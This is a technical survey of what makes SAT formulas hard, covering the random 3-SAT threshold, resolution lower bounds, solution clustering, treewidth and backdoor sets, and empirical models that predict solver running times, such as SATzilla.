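Most complete SAT solvers search by backtracking. The solver guesses a value for one variable and then applies unit propagation, which sets the last literal of a clause to true when all the others are false. If this makes every literal of some clause false, the solver has reached a conflict and goes back to try another value. Most modern solvers also use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which adds a clause after each conflict to rule out the combination of guesses that led to it.

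In 1991, Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor reported that the hard instances of several NP-complete problems occur near a critical value of some parameter. The following year, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque studied random 3-SAT using an early backtracking solver without clause learning. The solver made few recursive calls when formulas had few or many clauses per variable, and the most at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half of the formulas were satisfiable.

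The pattern also appears with newer solvers. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran the CDCL solver MiniSat on formulas with 75 variables. The median number of guesses peaked near a density of 4.26, and the share of satisfiable formulas dropped from almost all to almost none around the same density.

Zhan (2026), in *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT*, gives the usual explanation. At low density, there are so many solutions that most guesses lead to one. At high density, there are so many clauses that a wrong guess soon causes a conflict, which lets the solver discard large parts of the search tree. In between, solutions are rare or absent, but the solver has to guess many variables before it can rule out a branch.

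Both easy sides can be made quantitative. For densities below 3.145, Basse-O'Connor, Overgaard and Skjøtt (2025), in *On the Regularity of Random 2-SAT and 3-SAT*, calculated how many variables one can set blindly before the formula loses all its solutions. If the number is βn^(2/3), the formula stays satisfiable with a probability that approaches

e^(−α(β/2)³)

as n grows. With a million variables and α = 3, setting 10,000 of them blindly leaves a solution about 69% of the time, and setting 20,000 leaves one only 5% of the time. A solver does better than this because unit propagation corrects many of its guesses.

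On the other side, a rough calculation shows how quickly branches end. Suppose that a solver has fixed a fraction f of the variables. A clause shrinks to two literals if exactly one of its variables is among them and that literal is false, which has probability 3f(1 − f)²/2. The remaining (1 − f)n variables therefore have two-literal clauses at a density of 3αf(1 − f)/2. Random 2-SAT formulas are almost always unsatisfiable at densities above 1, and 2-SAT has a fast algorithm, so a typical branch can end once

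3αf(1 − f) = 2.

This gives f ≈ 0.19 at α = 4.27, f ≈ 0.07 at α = 10 and f ≈ 0.014 at α = 50. For 300 variables, the search tree has about 2⁵⁸, 2²² and 2⁴ branches respectively. Real solvers choose variables better and need far fewer branches near the threshold, but they follow the same trend. Problems at high densities are only comparatively easy, because f is constant at any fixed density and the number of branches still grows exponentially with n.

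### Where the solutions disappear

Counting solutions gives a simple upper bound on the density at which formulas stop being satisfiable. A clause with three different variables is false for one in eight assignments. Any given assignment therefore satisfies all αn clauses with probability (7/8)^(αn), and the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ(7/8)^(αn) = (2 × (7/8)^α)ⁿ.

The probability that a formula has a solution is at most the expected number of solutions. If the base 2 × (7/8)^α is below 1, this number shrinks to zero as n grows, so almost all formulas are unsatisfiable. That happens when

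α > ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19.

In experiments, the change occurs near α = 4.27, almost one clause per variable below the bound. The bound is too high because a few formulas have an enormous number of solutions, which raises the average. With 1,000 variables and α = 4.5, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, although nearly all such formulas have none.

In 1992, Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured that for every k there is a fixed threshold density below which the share of satisfiable formulas tends to one as n grows, and above which it tends to zero. They proved this for k = 2, where the threshold is 1. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition becomes sharp for every k, meaning that the range of densities over which it takes place shrinks to nothing. But Friedgut's theorem allows that range to keep moving as n grows, as Gamarnik (2026) explains in *The satisfiability conjecture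 for random k-SAT formulas*. *Proof of the Satisfiability Conjecture for Large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) ruled this out for all k above some large, unspecified constant, and proved that the threshold has exactly the value physicists had predicted.

The case k = 3 stayed open until 2026. In August, Carenini's *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* proved that the transition occurs within a range of order n/log n clauses, slightly improving the n/log log n bound that followed from Friedgut's work. This range was still too wide to prove that the clause-to-variable ratio at the transition converges as n grows. A later paper by Carenini proved convergence for every k ≥ 3, and OpenAI published another proof shortly afterwards.

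In OpenAI's argument, as Gamarnik explains it, we add random clauses to a formula one at a time and count how many we can add before it becomes unsatisfiable. Call a variable frozen if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause makes the formula unsatisfiable only if all k of its variables are frozen at values that make their literals false. If f of the n variables are frozen, this happens with probability (f/2n)^k.

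The proof first shows that frozen variables are rare. Averaged over the whole process, their expected number is at most of order n^(1/k). The number of clauses a formula can take therefore varies little from one run to the next. For k = 3, the standard deviation is at most of order n^(5/6), which is negligible compared with n.

The second part of the proof compares formulas of different sizes. It starts with a random formula on n variables, splits the variables into two halves, and replaces the clauses one by one with clauses whose variables all lie in the same half. This never makes the formula more likely to be satisfiable. For example, if k = 3 and all frozen variables lie in one half, a clause confined to a random half is four times as likely to destroy the last solutions as an unrestricted one. A large formula is therefore at least as likely to be satisfiable as two separate formulas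 of half the size with the same total number of clauses. Because the breaking point also varies little between runs, its typical value per variable can hardly fall as n grows. This value cannot exceed 2^k, so it must converge.

The 3-SAT threshold exists, but nobody has proved its exact value, which physicists predict is about 4.2667. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) cites 3.52 as the best proved lower bound, which comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions. Upper bounds fell from 5.191 to 4.506 and 4.4898 over several decades, and then to Vorobyev's 4.268 in October 2026. The following month, *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) proved that the threshold is at most the physicists' predicted value for every k ≥ 3, which is 4.26678429403 for k = 3.

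| k | Upper bound from counting solutions | Upper bound of Achlioptas and Vorobyev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.191 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 10.740 | 9.932 |
| 5 | 21.832 | 21.117 |
| 7 | 88.376 | 87.785 |
| 10 | 709.436 | 708.915 |

Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, proved a formula that locates the threshold for every k ≥ 3, though evaluating it requires minimising over an infinite family of trial functions. It is not yet known whether the formula always agrees with the physicists' simpler method. Panchenko also showed that at any fixed density above the threshold, even the best assignment violates a number of clauses proportional to n.

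### Exponential proofs above the threshold

A sharp threshold does not by itself make a problem hard. Random 2-SAT has a sharp threshold at a density of 1, but a polynomial-time algorithm solves every 2-SAT formula.

Above the threshold, the hard part of 3-SAT is proving that no solution exists. A backtracking solver does this, in effect, by resolution, a proof system with a single rule. For example, the rule derives (X₂ or X₃) from (X₁ or X₂) and (not X₁ or X₃), because X₂ must be true if X₁ is false, and X₃ must be true if X₁ is true. A proof of unsatisfiability repeats such steps until it derives a clause with no literals. The clauses that a CDCL solver adds after conflicts all follow by resolution, so its running time on an unsatisfiable formula is at least the length of the shortest resolution proof.

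In 1988, Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random formulas of high enough fixed density almost always need resolution proofs of exponential length. Later work extended this to every fixed density above the threshold. The running time per formula falls as the density rises, as in the calculation with f, but for standard solvers it never becomes polynomial at a fixed density.

These lower bounds apply to resolution, not to every possible algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that solves every 3-SAT formula in 2^(o(n)) steps and also counts its solutions. An internal Claude model found the result, which has a computer-checked proof. The new bound does not settle whether P ≠ NP, and it may still be large in practice. For instance, 2^(n/ln n) is also 2^(o(n)), but it is about 2¹⁴⁵ for n = 1,000.

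Froese, Grillo and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis when they argued that listing a network's linear regions is close to the best possible method for networks with few inputs. That conclusion no longer follows now that the hypothesis has been refuted. Their proof that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs still stands because it does not use the hypothesis.

### Solutions that algorithms cannot find

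Random k-SAT formulas below the threshold almost always have solutions, but for large k, no known algorithm finds them in polynomial time across much of that range. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) describes the best known algorithm, Amin Coja-Oghlan's, which finds solutions in polynomial time up to a density of about 2^k ln k / k. The threshold is about 2^k ln 2. For k = 20, these densities are about 157,000 and 727,000, ignoring corrections for finite k.

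The set of solutions breaks up at the same density at which the algorithm stops working. Physicists have described in detail how this happens, and Ding and colleagues summarise their account, though mathematicians have proved only parts of it. At low densities, nearly all solutions belong to one connected region, in which one can get from any solution to another by changing a few variables at a time. At the clustering density, this region splits into exponentially many separate clusters, each containing a negligible share of the solutions. At the higher condensation density, a few clusters hold most of the solutions. At the threshold, the last clusters vanish.

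Clusters make search difficult mainly because some variables are frozen within a cluster, meaning they have the same value in all its solutions. (Their values can differ between clusters, so they need not be frozen in the stricter sense used in OpenAI's proof.) To find a solution in a cluster where the number of frozen variables is proportional to n, an algorithm has to set them all correctly, and the chance of doing so by local decisions falls exponentially with n.

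He and colleagues list several families of algorithm that provably fail at or before a constant multiple of the clustering density. These families include belief propagation, which estimates each variable's value by passing messages between variables and clauses, and algorithms whose output is a low-degree polynomial in the formula. Many researchers suspect that all polynomial-time algorithms fail in that region, but no one has proved it.

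The pattern is much less clear for small k. In *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling*, Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues (2025) tested simulated annealing on random formulas. This algorithm starts from a random assignment and repeatedly proposes to flip one variable. It accepts the flip if the number of violated clauses does not rise, and with probability e^(−Δ/T) if the number rises by Δ, where T is a "temperature" that is slowly lowered to zero. For small k, annealing found solutions beyond both the clustering density, which is about 3.86 for 3-SAT, and the condensation density.

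The density at which annealing starts to fail also depends on how long it runs. Angelini and colleagues let the running time grow as the square or the cube of the number of variables, n, and looked for the density at which the success rate stops rising with n and starts falling. They found a different density for each running time, so even one algorithm on one family of formulas has no single density at which it starts to fail.

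Clustering can also wrongly suggest that a problem is hard. In XOR-SAT, each constraint fixes whether an even or odd number of its variables are true. Its solutions form well-separated clusters much like those of k-SAT, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for linear equations, solves every instance in polynomial time. Angelini and colleagues mention another easy problem, finding shortest paths in sparse random graphs, whose solutions have gaps that would suggest hardness. The shape of the solution set is therefore evidence about particular algorithms, mostly those that make local changes, and an algorithm that uses some other property of the problem can still solve it efficiently.

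### Mixing clauses of two lengths

Formulas that mix two-literal and three-literal clauses separate cost from the threshold more directly. In 2+p-SAT, a fraction p of the clauses have three literals and the rest have two, so p = 0 is 2-SAT and p = 1 is 3-SAT. Basse-O'Connor and colleagues recall an earlier result about such mixtures: one can add at least 2n/3 random three-literal clauses to a random 2-SAT formula below its threshold, and it almost always stays satisfiable. At the 2-SAT threshold there are n two-literal clauses, so this corresponds to

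p = (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.4.

Up to p = 0.4, then, the two-literal clauses alone determine when the formula becomes unsatisfiable.

In 1999, Rémi Monasson and colleagues measured how much work a solver did on formulas at the threshold for different values of p. The work grew roughly in proportion to n when p was below about 0.4 and exponentially when p was larger. All of these mixtures have a threshold, so the existence of a threshold doesn't imply that the formulas there are hard.

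Dimitris Achlioptas, Paul Beame and Michael Molloy gave a rigorous example in 2001. They took random formulas with n variables, slightly fewer than n two-literal clauses, and enough three-literal clauses to make the formulas almost always unsatisfiable. These need exponentially long resolution proofs. If the number of two-literal clauses is slightly above n, there is almost always a proof of linear length, because the two-literal clauses already contradict each other. Both kinds of formula are unsatisfiable and have nearly the same density, but a standard solver can quickly refute only the second kind.

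### Formulas from industry

CDCL solvers routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables when engineers use them to check circuits and software. Random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold become impractical with far fewer variables. Basse-O'Connor and colleagues quote Donald Knuth's observation that unit clauses, which have one literal and so force a variable's value immediately, are almost everywhere in practical formulas. As a result, the search often branches only dozens of times.

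Clause density is a poor predictor of how hard such formulas are to solve, because it averages over parts that may have nothing in common. For example, a hard random formula with 300 variables and 1,281 clauses has a density of 4.27. Adding 10,000 new variables and 10,000 clauses that contain only those variables, none of them negated, lowers the density to 1.1. Setting all the new variables to true satisfies the new clauses and leaves the original formula to solve, so the problem is as hard as before. Researchers have proposed several measures of structure that are less easily distorted in this way.

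**Treewidth** measures how close a formula is to being a tree. Draw a graph with one point per variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. Then arrange the variables in overlapping groups, and connect the groups in a tree, such that

- the variables of each clause appear together in at least one group, and
- the groups that contain any given variable are connected to each other.

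The treewidth w is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible. A formula whose clauses each use three consecutive variables has treewidth 2, since the groups {X₁, X₂, X₃}, {X₂, X₃, X₄} and so on form a chain.

An algorithm can solve the formula by working from the leaves of this tree to its root. For each group, it lists the possible assignments, of which there are at most 2^(w+1), and keeps those that agree with some surviving assignment of each group below. The running time is 2^(w+1) times a polynomial in the size of the formula, so SAT is fixed-parameter tractable in the treewidth. For the chain with a million variables, the algorithm checks about eight million cases.

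Formulas with low treewidth are guaranteed to be easy, but formulas with high treewidth can be easy too. For example, the formula that contains every clause of three variables without negations has treewidth n − 1, the highest possible, and setting all variables to true satisfies it. Computing treewidth exactly is NP-hard, but estimates for industrial formulas often run to hundreds or more, which makes the factor 2^(w+1) astronomical. CDCL solvers still solve many of these formulas quickly, so low treewidth can't be the main reason for their speed.

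A **backdoor set** is a set of variables whose values make the rest of the formula easy to solve. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Selman introduced the idea in 2003. Their definition depends on a chosen fast method that solves only certain formulas, such as unit propagation or the algorithm for 2-SAT. A set of variables is a strong backdoor if the fast method can solve what remains of the formula after any assignment to the set. It is a weak backdoor if at least one assignment lets the fast method find a solution. A formula with a strong backdoor of b variables splits into at most 2ᵇ easy cases.

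Bollig's three-clause formula has a strong backdoor with a single variable, X₂. Every clause contains X₂ or its negation, so setting X₂ to true or false leaves clauses with at most two literals, which the 2-SAT algorithm can solve. The unstable neurons of a verification query also form a strong backdoor, because once each is fixed as active or inactive, linear programming can solve the remaining problem quickly.

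Williams and colleagues found small backdoors in practical formulas. One formula, from a logistics planning problem, had about 6,800 variables and a backdoor of only 12. A short search can therefore be enough if the solver chooses the right variables, but finding a smallest backdoor is itself a hard problem. Philip Kilby and colleagues reported in 2005 that the running time of a backtracking solver appeared to correlate with the size of strong backdoors but not with the size or number of weak ones. This makes sense because a weak backdoor helps only if the solver picks the right values as well as the right variables.

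**Community structure** takes less computation to estimate. It is how well the variables divide into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The usual measure is modularity, which is the sum, over all groups, of the share of the graph's lines that lie inside the group minus the square of the group's share of line ends. If 20 groups have equal shares of the line ends and 90% of the lines lie inside groups, the modularity is 0.9 − 20 × (1/20)² = 0.85. Industrial formulas tend to have high modularity and random ones low modularity.

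In 2014, Zack Newsham and colleagues found that modularity and the number of communities predicted the running time of CDCL solvers on industrial formulas better than the numbers of variables and clauses did. But high modularity does not make a formula easy. A formula made of 20 hard random formulas with no shared variables has a modularity of at least 0.95, yet it is at least as hard to solve as any of its parts. In 2016, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved a similar result for a less artificial case, random formulas generated to have the community structure of industrial ones. These formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs when they have few communities, despite their high modularity. Industrial formulas must therefore have some further property that makes them easy.

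In 2017, Edward Zulkoski and colleagues compared treewidth, backdoors and community structure on nearly 7,000 industrial and specially constructed formulas. Each measure alone correlated only weakly with a CDCL solver's running time. Some combinations did much better in a regression, and researchers have had the most success predicting running times by combining measures in this way.

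## How is a SAT solver's running time predicted from a formula?

An empirical hardness model is a statistical model that predicts a solver's running time from measurements of a problem instance that are quick to compute. Kevin Leyton-Brown, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham introduced such models in 2002 for combinatorial auctions, and Nudelman and colleagues applied them to SAT in 2004. Building one requires a large set of instances that the solver has already attempted, but no theory of why an instance is hard.

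### Building a model

The most thorough account is by Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Collect instances of the kind whose running times you want to predict.
2. Run the solver on each one, with a time limit, and record how long it takes.
3. Compute the same list of instance features for each one.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of the running time from the features.
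5. Test the regression on instances that played no part in fitting it.

Running times on a single set of formulas can range from a hundredth of a second to an hour, so without the logarithm a few very long runs would dominate the fit. The logarithm also turns errors into ratios. A typical error of 0.47 in log₁₀ of the running time means a prediction that is wrong by a factor of 10^0.47, or about 3.

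The simplest regression in common use is ridge regression. It predicts the log running time as a weighted sum of the features, with weights

w = (XᵀX + εI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X has one row of features per instance, y lists the log running times, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that discourages large weights. Researchers usually add products of pairs of features, so that the model can represent effects that depend on two features at once.

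A random forest consists of regression trees, each of which repeatedly splits the training instances in two by comparing one feature with a threshold. Suppose four formulas took 1, 1.6, 630 and 1,000 seconds, so their log₁₀ times are 0, 0.2, 2.8 and 3. The squared distances from their mean sum to 7.88. If some feature separates the two fast formulas from the two slow ones, the squared distances from the two group means sum to only 0.04, so the tree would use that split. The splits place a new formula in a small group, and the tree predicts that group's mean log time. Hutter and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten trees, and considered only a random half of the features at each split so that the trees would differ.

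### What to measure

Hutter and colleagues computed 138 features of each formula, after a standard program had simplified it.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 | Variables and clauses, before and after simplification |
| Graph structure | 29 | How many clauses each variable appears in; how tightly clauses cluster |
| Balance | 13 | Ratio of positive to negative literals |
| Closeness to Horn form | 6 | Share of clauses with at most one positive literal |
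| Linear-programming relaxation | 6 | How far the solution is from whole numbers |
| Backtracking probes | 7 | Number of unit propagations; estimated size of the search tree |
| Local-search probes | 22 | Best solution found in two seconds |
| Clause-learning probes | 18 | Number and length of clauses learned in two seconds |
| Survey propagation | 18 | Estimated probability that a variable has the same value in every solution |
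| Timing | 12 | How long the other features took to compute |

Some groups of features measure how close a formula is to an easy problem, such as a formula made only of Horn clauses, which a fast algorithm can solve. The linear-programming features come from a relaxation in which each variable can take any value between 0 and 1 and the literals of each clause must sum to at least 1. In 3-SAT, setting every variable to ½ always meets this requirement, so solving the relaxation can't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. But how close its best solution is to whole numbers still helps predict running time.

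Probing features come from running a solver briefly and recording what happens. One of them uses a method that Donald Knuth proposed in 1975 for estimating the size of a search tree. The program follows a random path down the tree until it reaches a contradiction at depth d, then estimates the number of leaves as 2ᵈ. A random path reaches a given leaf at depth d with probability 2⁻ᵈ, so each leaf contributes 1 to the expected estimate. In a tree with one leaf at depth 1 and two at depth 2, the estimate is 2 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages to the correct 3. Hutter and colleagues found this estimate very useful for predicting the running time of complete solvers on unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas.

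Probes are powerful because they measure search directly, including effects of structure that nobody has thought to describe. Probes with local search often help to predict even the running time of a tree search. However, probes take time to compute, as do some of the graph and linear-programming features. For the solver MiniSat on industrial formulas, predictions from trivial features such as size were typically off by a factor of 9. Adding the quicker features, which include the two-second probes, reduced this to 3.7 and took 24 seconds per formula on average. The full set reduced it only to 3.3 and took 231 seconds. MiniSat itself averaged 1,146 seconds on these formulas, so even the full set could be worth computing. On a set of software verification formulas, however, MiniSat needed only 0.89 seconds on average, while the quicker features took 4.9 seconds and the full set 59.

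### How accurate are the predictions?

Hutter and colleagues compared six kinds of regression on 11 algorithms for SAT, mixed-integer programming and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of points. They report 35 "instance distributions", which are pairings of an algorithm with a set of instances; the sets themselves number 17, and some are unions of others. Every run had a limit of one hour. Random forests were the best method overall and the best on every SAT benchmark. These are some of their results on unseen instances:

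| Solver and instances | Mean running time (s) | Error in log₁₀ | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, woodpecker conservation | 364 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| MiniSat, software verification | 0.89 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| MiniSat, all SAT competition formulas | 2,009 | 0.47 | 3 |
| CryptoMiniSat, industrial formulas | 1,921 | 0.72 | 5 |
| tnm, random satisfiable formulas | 568 | 0.88 | 8 |
| LK-H, well-known travelling salesman problems | 429 | 1.06 | 11 |
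| Gurobi, varied mixed-integer programs | 992 | 1.17 | 15 |

The predictions for the competition formulas are the most impressive, because this set mixes industrial, handmade and random formulas, and MiniSat's running times on it varied by almost six orders of magnitude. Separate forests for the three kinds had errors of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.37, and a single forest for all of them had an error of 0.47, so combining them lost very little accuracy. The near-perfect result for woodpecker conservation is less impressive. Those instances are 20 random variants of each of 99 combinations of a map and a budget, so for most test instances, the training set included other variants of the same combination.

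Predictions were worst for small or very mixed sets of instances. The travelling salesman set had only 63 instances, and the full set of features predicted no better than trivial ones such as the number of points and the average distance between them. On the varied mixed-integer programs, ridge regression sometimes failed completely. Its error in log₁₀ running time for the solver CPLEX was 2.7 × 10⁸, because it extrapolated to absurd values for a few unusual instances. A random forest can't do this because it only averages running times from its training data, but this also means it can't predict a running time longer than the longest in that data.

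Training can take little computing time. In another experiment, Hutter and colleagues varied the settings of CPLEX and of the SAT solver SPEAR, and predicted running times for new settings on new instances. Most models reached correlations of 0.9 or higher between true and predicted running times after a few hundred training runs, and 30 runs were enough on one uniform set of mixed-integer programs. If each run is limited to 300 seconds, 150 runs take at most 12.5 hours on one machine.

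Predictions can have a correlation of 0.9 with actual running times and still have large errors when running times vary so much. For example, if the log₁₀ running times have a standard deviation of 1.5, a well-calibrated model with a correlation of about 0.95 has a typical error of 0.47, which is a factor of 3 in running time. Its predictions are accurate enough to distinguish a one-minute run from a day-long one, but not a 40-minute run from a 90-minute one.

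### SATzilla

The best-known application of these models is SATzilla, a program that computes a formula's features, predicts how long each of several solvers would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. This works because the solver that is best on average is often a poor choice for a particular formula.

SATzilla won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions. At the time it used ridge regression, whose predictions were accurate to within about a factor of ten. SATzilla could still choose solvers well despite such errors, because only the order of the predictions matters for that choice. If one solver needs ten seconds and another needs a day, the model can be wrong by a factor of ten about both and still pick the faster one. Deciding whether a problem is worth attempting requires more accurate predictions, because it depends on the predicted time itself.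 The developers later switched to random forests, which improved SATzilla further.

Researchers now usually score a selector by how much of the possible gain it achieves. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) uses the formula

100 × (SBS − X)/(SBS − VBS).

Here X is the selector's average running time, SBS is that of the single best solver, and VBS is that of a hypothetical selector that always picks the fastest solver. A timeout counts as ten times the time limit. If SBS is 2,000 seconds, VBS is 500 and X is 800, the selector has closed 80% of the gap between SBS and VBS. A score below zero means the selector did worse than using the single best solver for everything, as a random forest did in two of the paper's test scenarios.

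The same approach extends to SMT solvers, which some neural network verifiers use. *Bit-Vector CHC Solving for Binary Analysis and Binary Analysis for Bit-Vector CHC* (2026) describes MachSMT, which chooses an SMT solver using 196 features that can be computed without running a solver. Both MachSMT and SATzilla have done well in competitions.

### Predicting the answer

A solver's running time depends on different factors for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so knowing which kind a formula is helps predict the time. *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT* (Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2007) trained a separate model for each kind and combined their predictions using the estimated probability that the formula was satisfiable. On random 3-SAT formulas with 400 variables at the satisfiability threshold, where half of the formulas are satisfiable, the estimates of satisfiability were correct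 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of that accuracy was spurious, because a short probing run sometimes solves the formula. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, therefore repeated the experiment without probes. They generated 1,000 formulas at the threshold for each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, and used 61 features whose computation cannot solve the formula. At 600 variables, a complete solver took a median of ten hours. A forest of 99 decision trees correctly predicted satisfiability about 70% to 75% of the time, with no sign that accuracy fell as the formulas grew. At 400 variables, its accuracy was 72%, well below the earlier study's 86%.

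Two features accounted for most of this. One is the balance of each variable's occurrences. If variable i appears Pᵢ times without negation and Nᵢ times with it, the feature is the average over all variables of

2 × |½ − Pᵢ/(Pᵢ + Nᵢ)|.

One feature is based on the difference between the number of positive and negative occurrences of each variable, divided by their total. This is 0 for a variable that appears equally often in both forms and 1 for one that appears in only one form. A variable with nine positive and four negative occurrences scores 0.38. The more lopsided the variables are, the more clauses a solver can satisfy by setting each variable to make its more common form true. The other feature measures how much the variables' distances from the nearer of 0 and 1 vary in the solution of the linear-programming relaxation.

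A tree that used only these two features, trained on 100-variable formulas, was right more than 65% of the time at every formula size tested. It predicts "satisfiable" if the variation in distance is above average. If the variation is below average, it predicts "unsatisfiable" for balanced formulas and "satisfiable" for lopsided ones. The "unsatisfiable" predictions were the most reliable, at 70% to 80%, while the "satisfiable" predictions for lopsided formulas were no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues conjectured that the tree stays better than guessing however large the formulas become, which would make it a rare simple rule that predicts something about hard formulas without any search.

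Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, gave a neural network the formula itself instead of handmade features. They represented the formula as a table with a row for each clause, a column for each variable, and an entry wherever a variable appears in a clause. Each layer updates an entry using its own value and the averages over its row, its column and the whole table. Reordering the clauses or variables therefore cannot change the prediction, just as it cannot change whether the formula is satisfiable. Ordinary image-recognition networks lack this property, and their accuracy never exceeded 50.5%.

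With 10,000 formulas of each size, the network's accuracy reached 84% at 600 variables, compared with 81% for random forests trained on the handmade features of Xu and colleagues. Each test set had only 1,000 formulas, so that gap at a single size could easily be due to chance. The averages over all 11 sizes, about 79% for the network and 73% for the forests, are stronger evidence. The network took at least 40 hours to train, but at 600 variables it made a prediction more than a hundred times faster than a program could compute the handmade features.

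### Graph networks and language models since 2025

A graph neural network represents a formula as a graph of literals and clauses, and repeatedly updates each node using its neighbours. Most recent work trains such networks to find satisfying assignments or to decide satisfiability. Running times have received less attention, but Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025) included predicting SAT solvers' performance in *GraphBench*, a standard suite of tests for graph networks. They name generalisation to data unlike the training data as a main challenge for current methods across the suite.

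Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025), in *MILP-SAT-GNN*, proved that standard graph networks cannot always distinguish satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas within a class of formulas called foldable. Giving the nodes random starting values removes this limitation on any finite set of formulas.

Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, identified a bottleneck in the graph. The measure is a form of curvature, which is negative for an edge when its two ends have few other short connections. For a literal that appears in dᵢ clauses and a clause with dⱼ literals, each number being at least two, the curvature of the edge between them is at least

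2/dᵢ + 2/dⱼ − 2.

As the clause density of random k-SAT grows, the curvature tends to 2/k − 2, which is −4/3 for 3-SAT and −3/2 for 4-SAT. Information from many distant nodes must then pass through a few edges, and the network can't fit it all into a fixed-length list of numbers. On random 3-SAT formulas with 256 variables, the network NeuroSAT became less likely to find a solution as the average curvature fell. Since curvature falls steadily as density rises, this drop could be due to the bottleneck or to the ordinary difficulty of the formulas.

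*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) points out that NeuroSAT takes far longer to train than to solve one instance, whereas classical heuristics need no training.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) tests language models on random 3-SAT. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* measured how often such models recognised unsatisfiable formulas of low density. It tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1 on formulas with up to 140 variables, but most of the other models only on smaller formulas because the trend was already clear. Current models are much stronger than o1, but a SAT solver settles random formulas of this size in a fraction of a second, so these tests measure a model's reasoning and don't offer a way to predict hard instances with less computation.

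Language technology may be more useful for producing features. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* replaces handmade features with a text embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained model computes from the text of the instance, and finds that these embeddings distinguish instances well enough to choose solvers effectively. *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026) uses AI agents to build the programs that compute features. If either method works for verification queries, researchers could avoid much of the feature design that took a decade for SAT.

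### Timeouts in the training data

When a run hits its time limit, we know only that the true running time is longer. Statisticians call such a data point censored. Researchers usually record the limit as the running time, which makes hard instances look easier than they are and can make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, the solver lp_solve averaged 3,034 seconds on the varied mixed-integer programs with a limit of 3,600, so most of its runs must have ended at or near the limit. A random forest's error in predicting lp_solve's running times was only 0.49, less than half its error for Gurobi, but for many instances it only had to predict a timeout.

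Hutter and colleagues tested a method from survival analysis, which estimates lifetimes when some subjects are still alive. The method fits a model to the completed runs, uses it to estimate how long each censored run would have taken, refits the model with these estimates, and repeats. Suppose the model predicts a log₁₀ running time of 1.5 (32 seconds) with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the run hit a limit of 100 seconds. Only the part of the predicted distribution above 100 seconds is still possible. Its mean is 2.26 on the log₁₀ scale, so the method uses about 183 seconds for that run instead of 100.

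To test this, they cut off CPLEX's training runs after one second and compared the predictions with the true running times. Discarding the runs that reached this limit made the predictions consistently too low. Recording them as one second gave good predictions for running times up to one second, but not for longer ones. The survival method gave unbiased predictions up to about two seconds, which is little help when running times span several orders of magnitude. Predictions of longer times were much better when the limits varied between instances, because some long runs then finished.

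A model trained on solver runs with a one-hour limit can learn to predict whether a run will finish within an hour, but its training data contain almost no information about whether the unfinished runs would have taken a day or a century.

### Running times that vary by chance

Many solvers make random choices, so their running time on one formula varies from run to run. In 1997, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and Nuno Crato repeatedly ran a randomised backtracking solver on the same puzzle, a partly filled Latin square. Most runs were short, but the average kept jumping as they added more runs, because a few were extremely long. Running times like these have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the probability of a run taking longer than t falls only as a power of t. If that probability is t^(−½), half of the runs take longer than 4 steps, one in a hundred takes longer than 10,000, and the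 expected running time is infinite. Most modern solvers restart regularly, which cuts off many of these long runs.

Even without a heavy tail, random variation between runs limits how accurately any model can predict a running time. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle that the running times of well-tuned local search on a single random 3-SAT formula tend to follow an exponential distribution. The log₁₀ of an exponentially distributed time has a standard deviation of 0.56, so even a perfect model's error in predicting single runs would be at least that large. Hutter and colleagues' random forest had an error of 0.66 for SAPS, a local-search solver. If SAPS's running times on each formula are exponentially distributed, about 70% of the forest's squared error was unavoidable.

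Running times can vary just as widely across formulas. At 500 variables, Xu and colleagues found much more variation among satisfiable formulas than among unsatisfiable ones. A complete solver has to rule out every assignment to prove a formula unsatisfiable, but it can find a solution early or late in its search.

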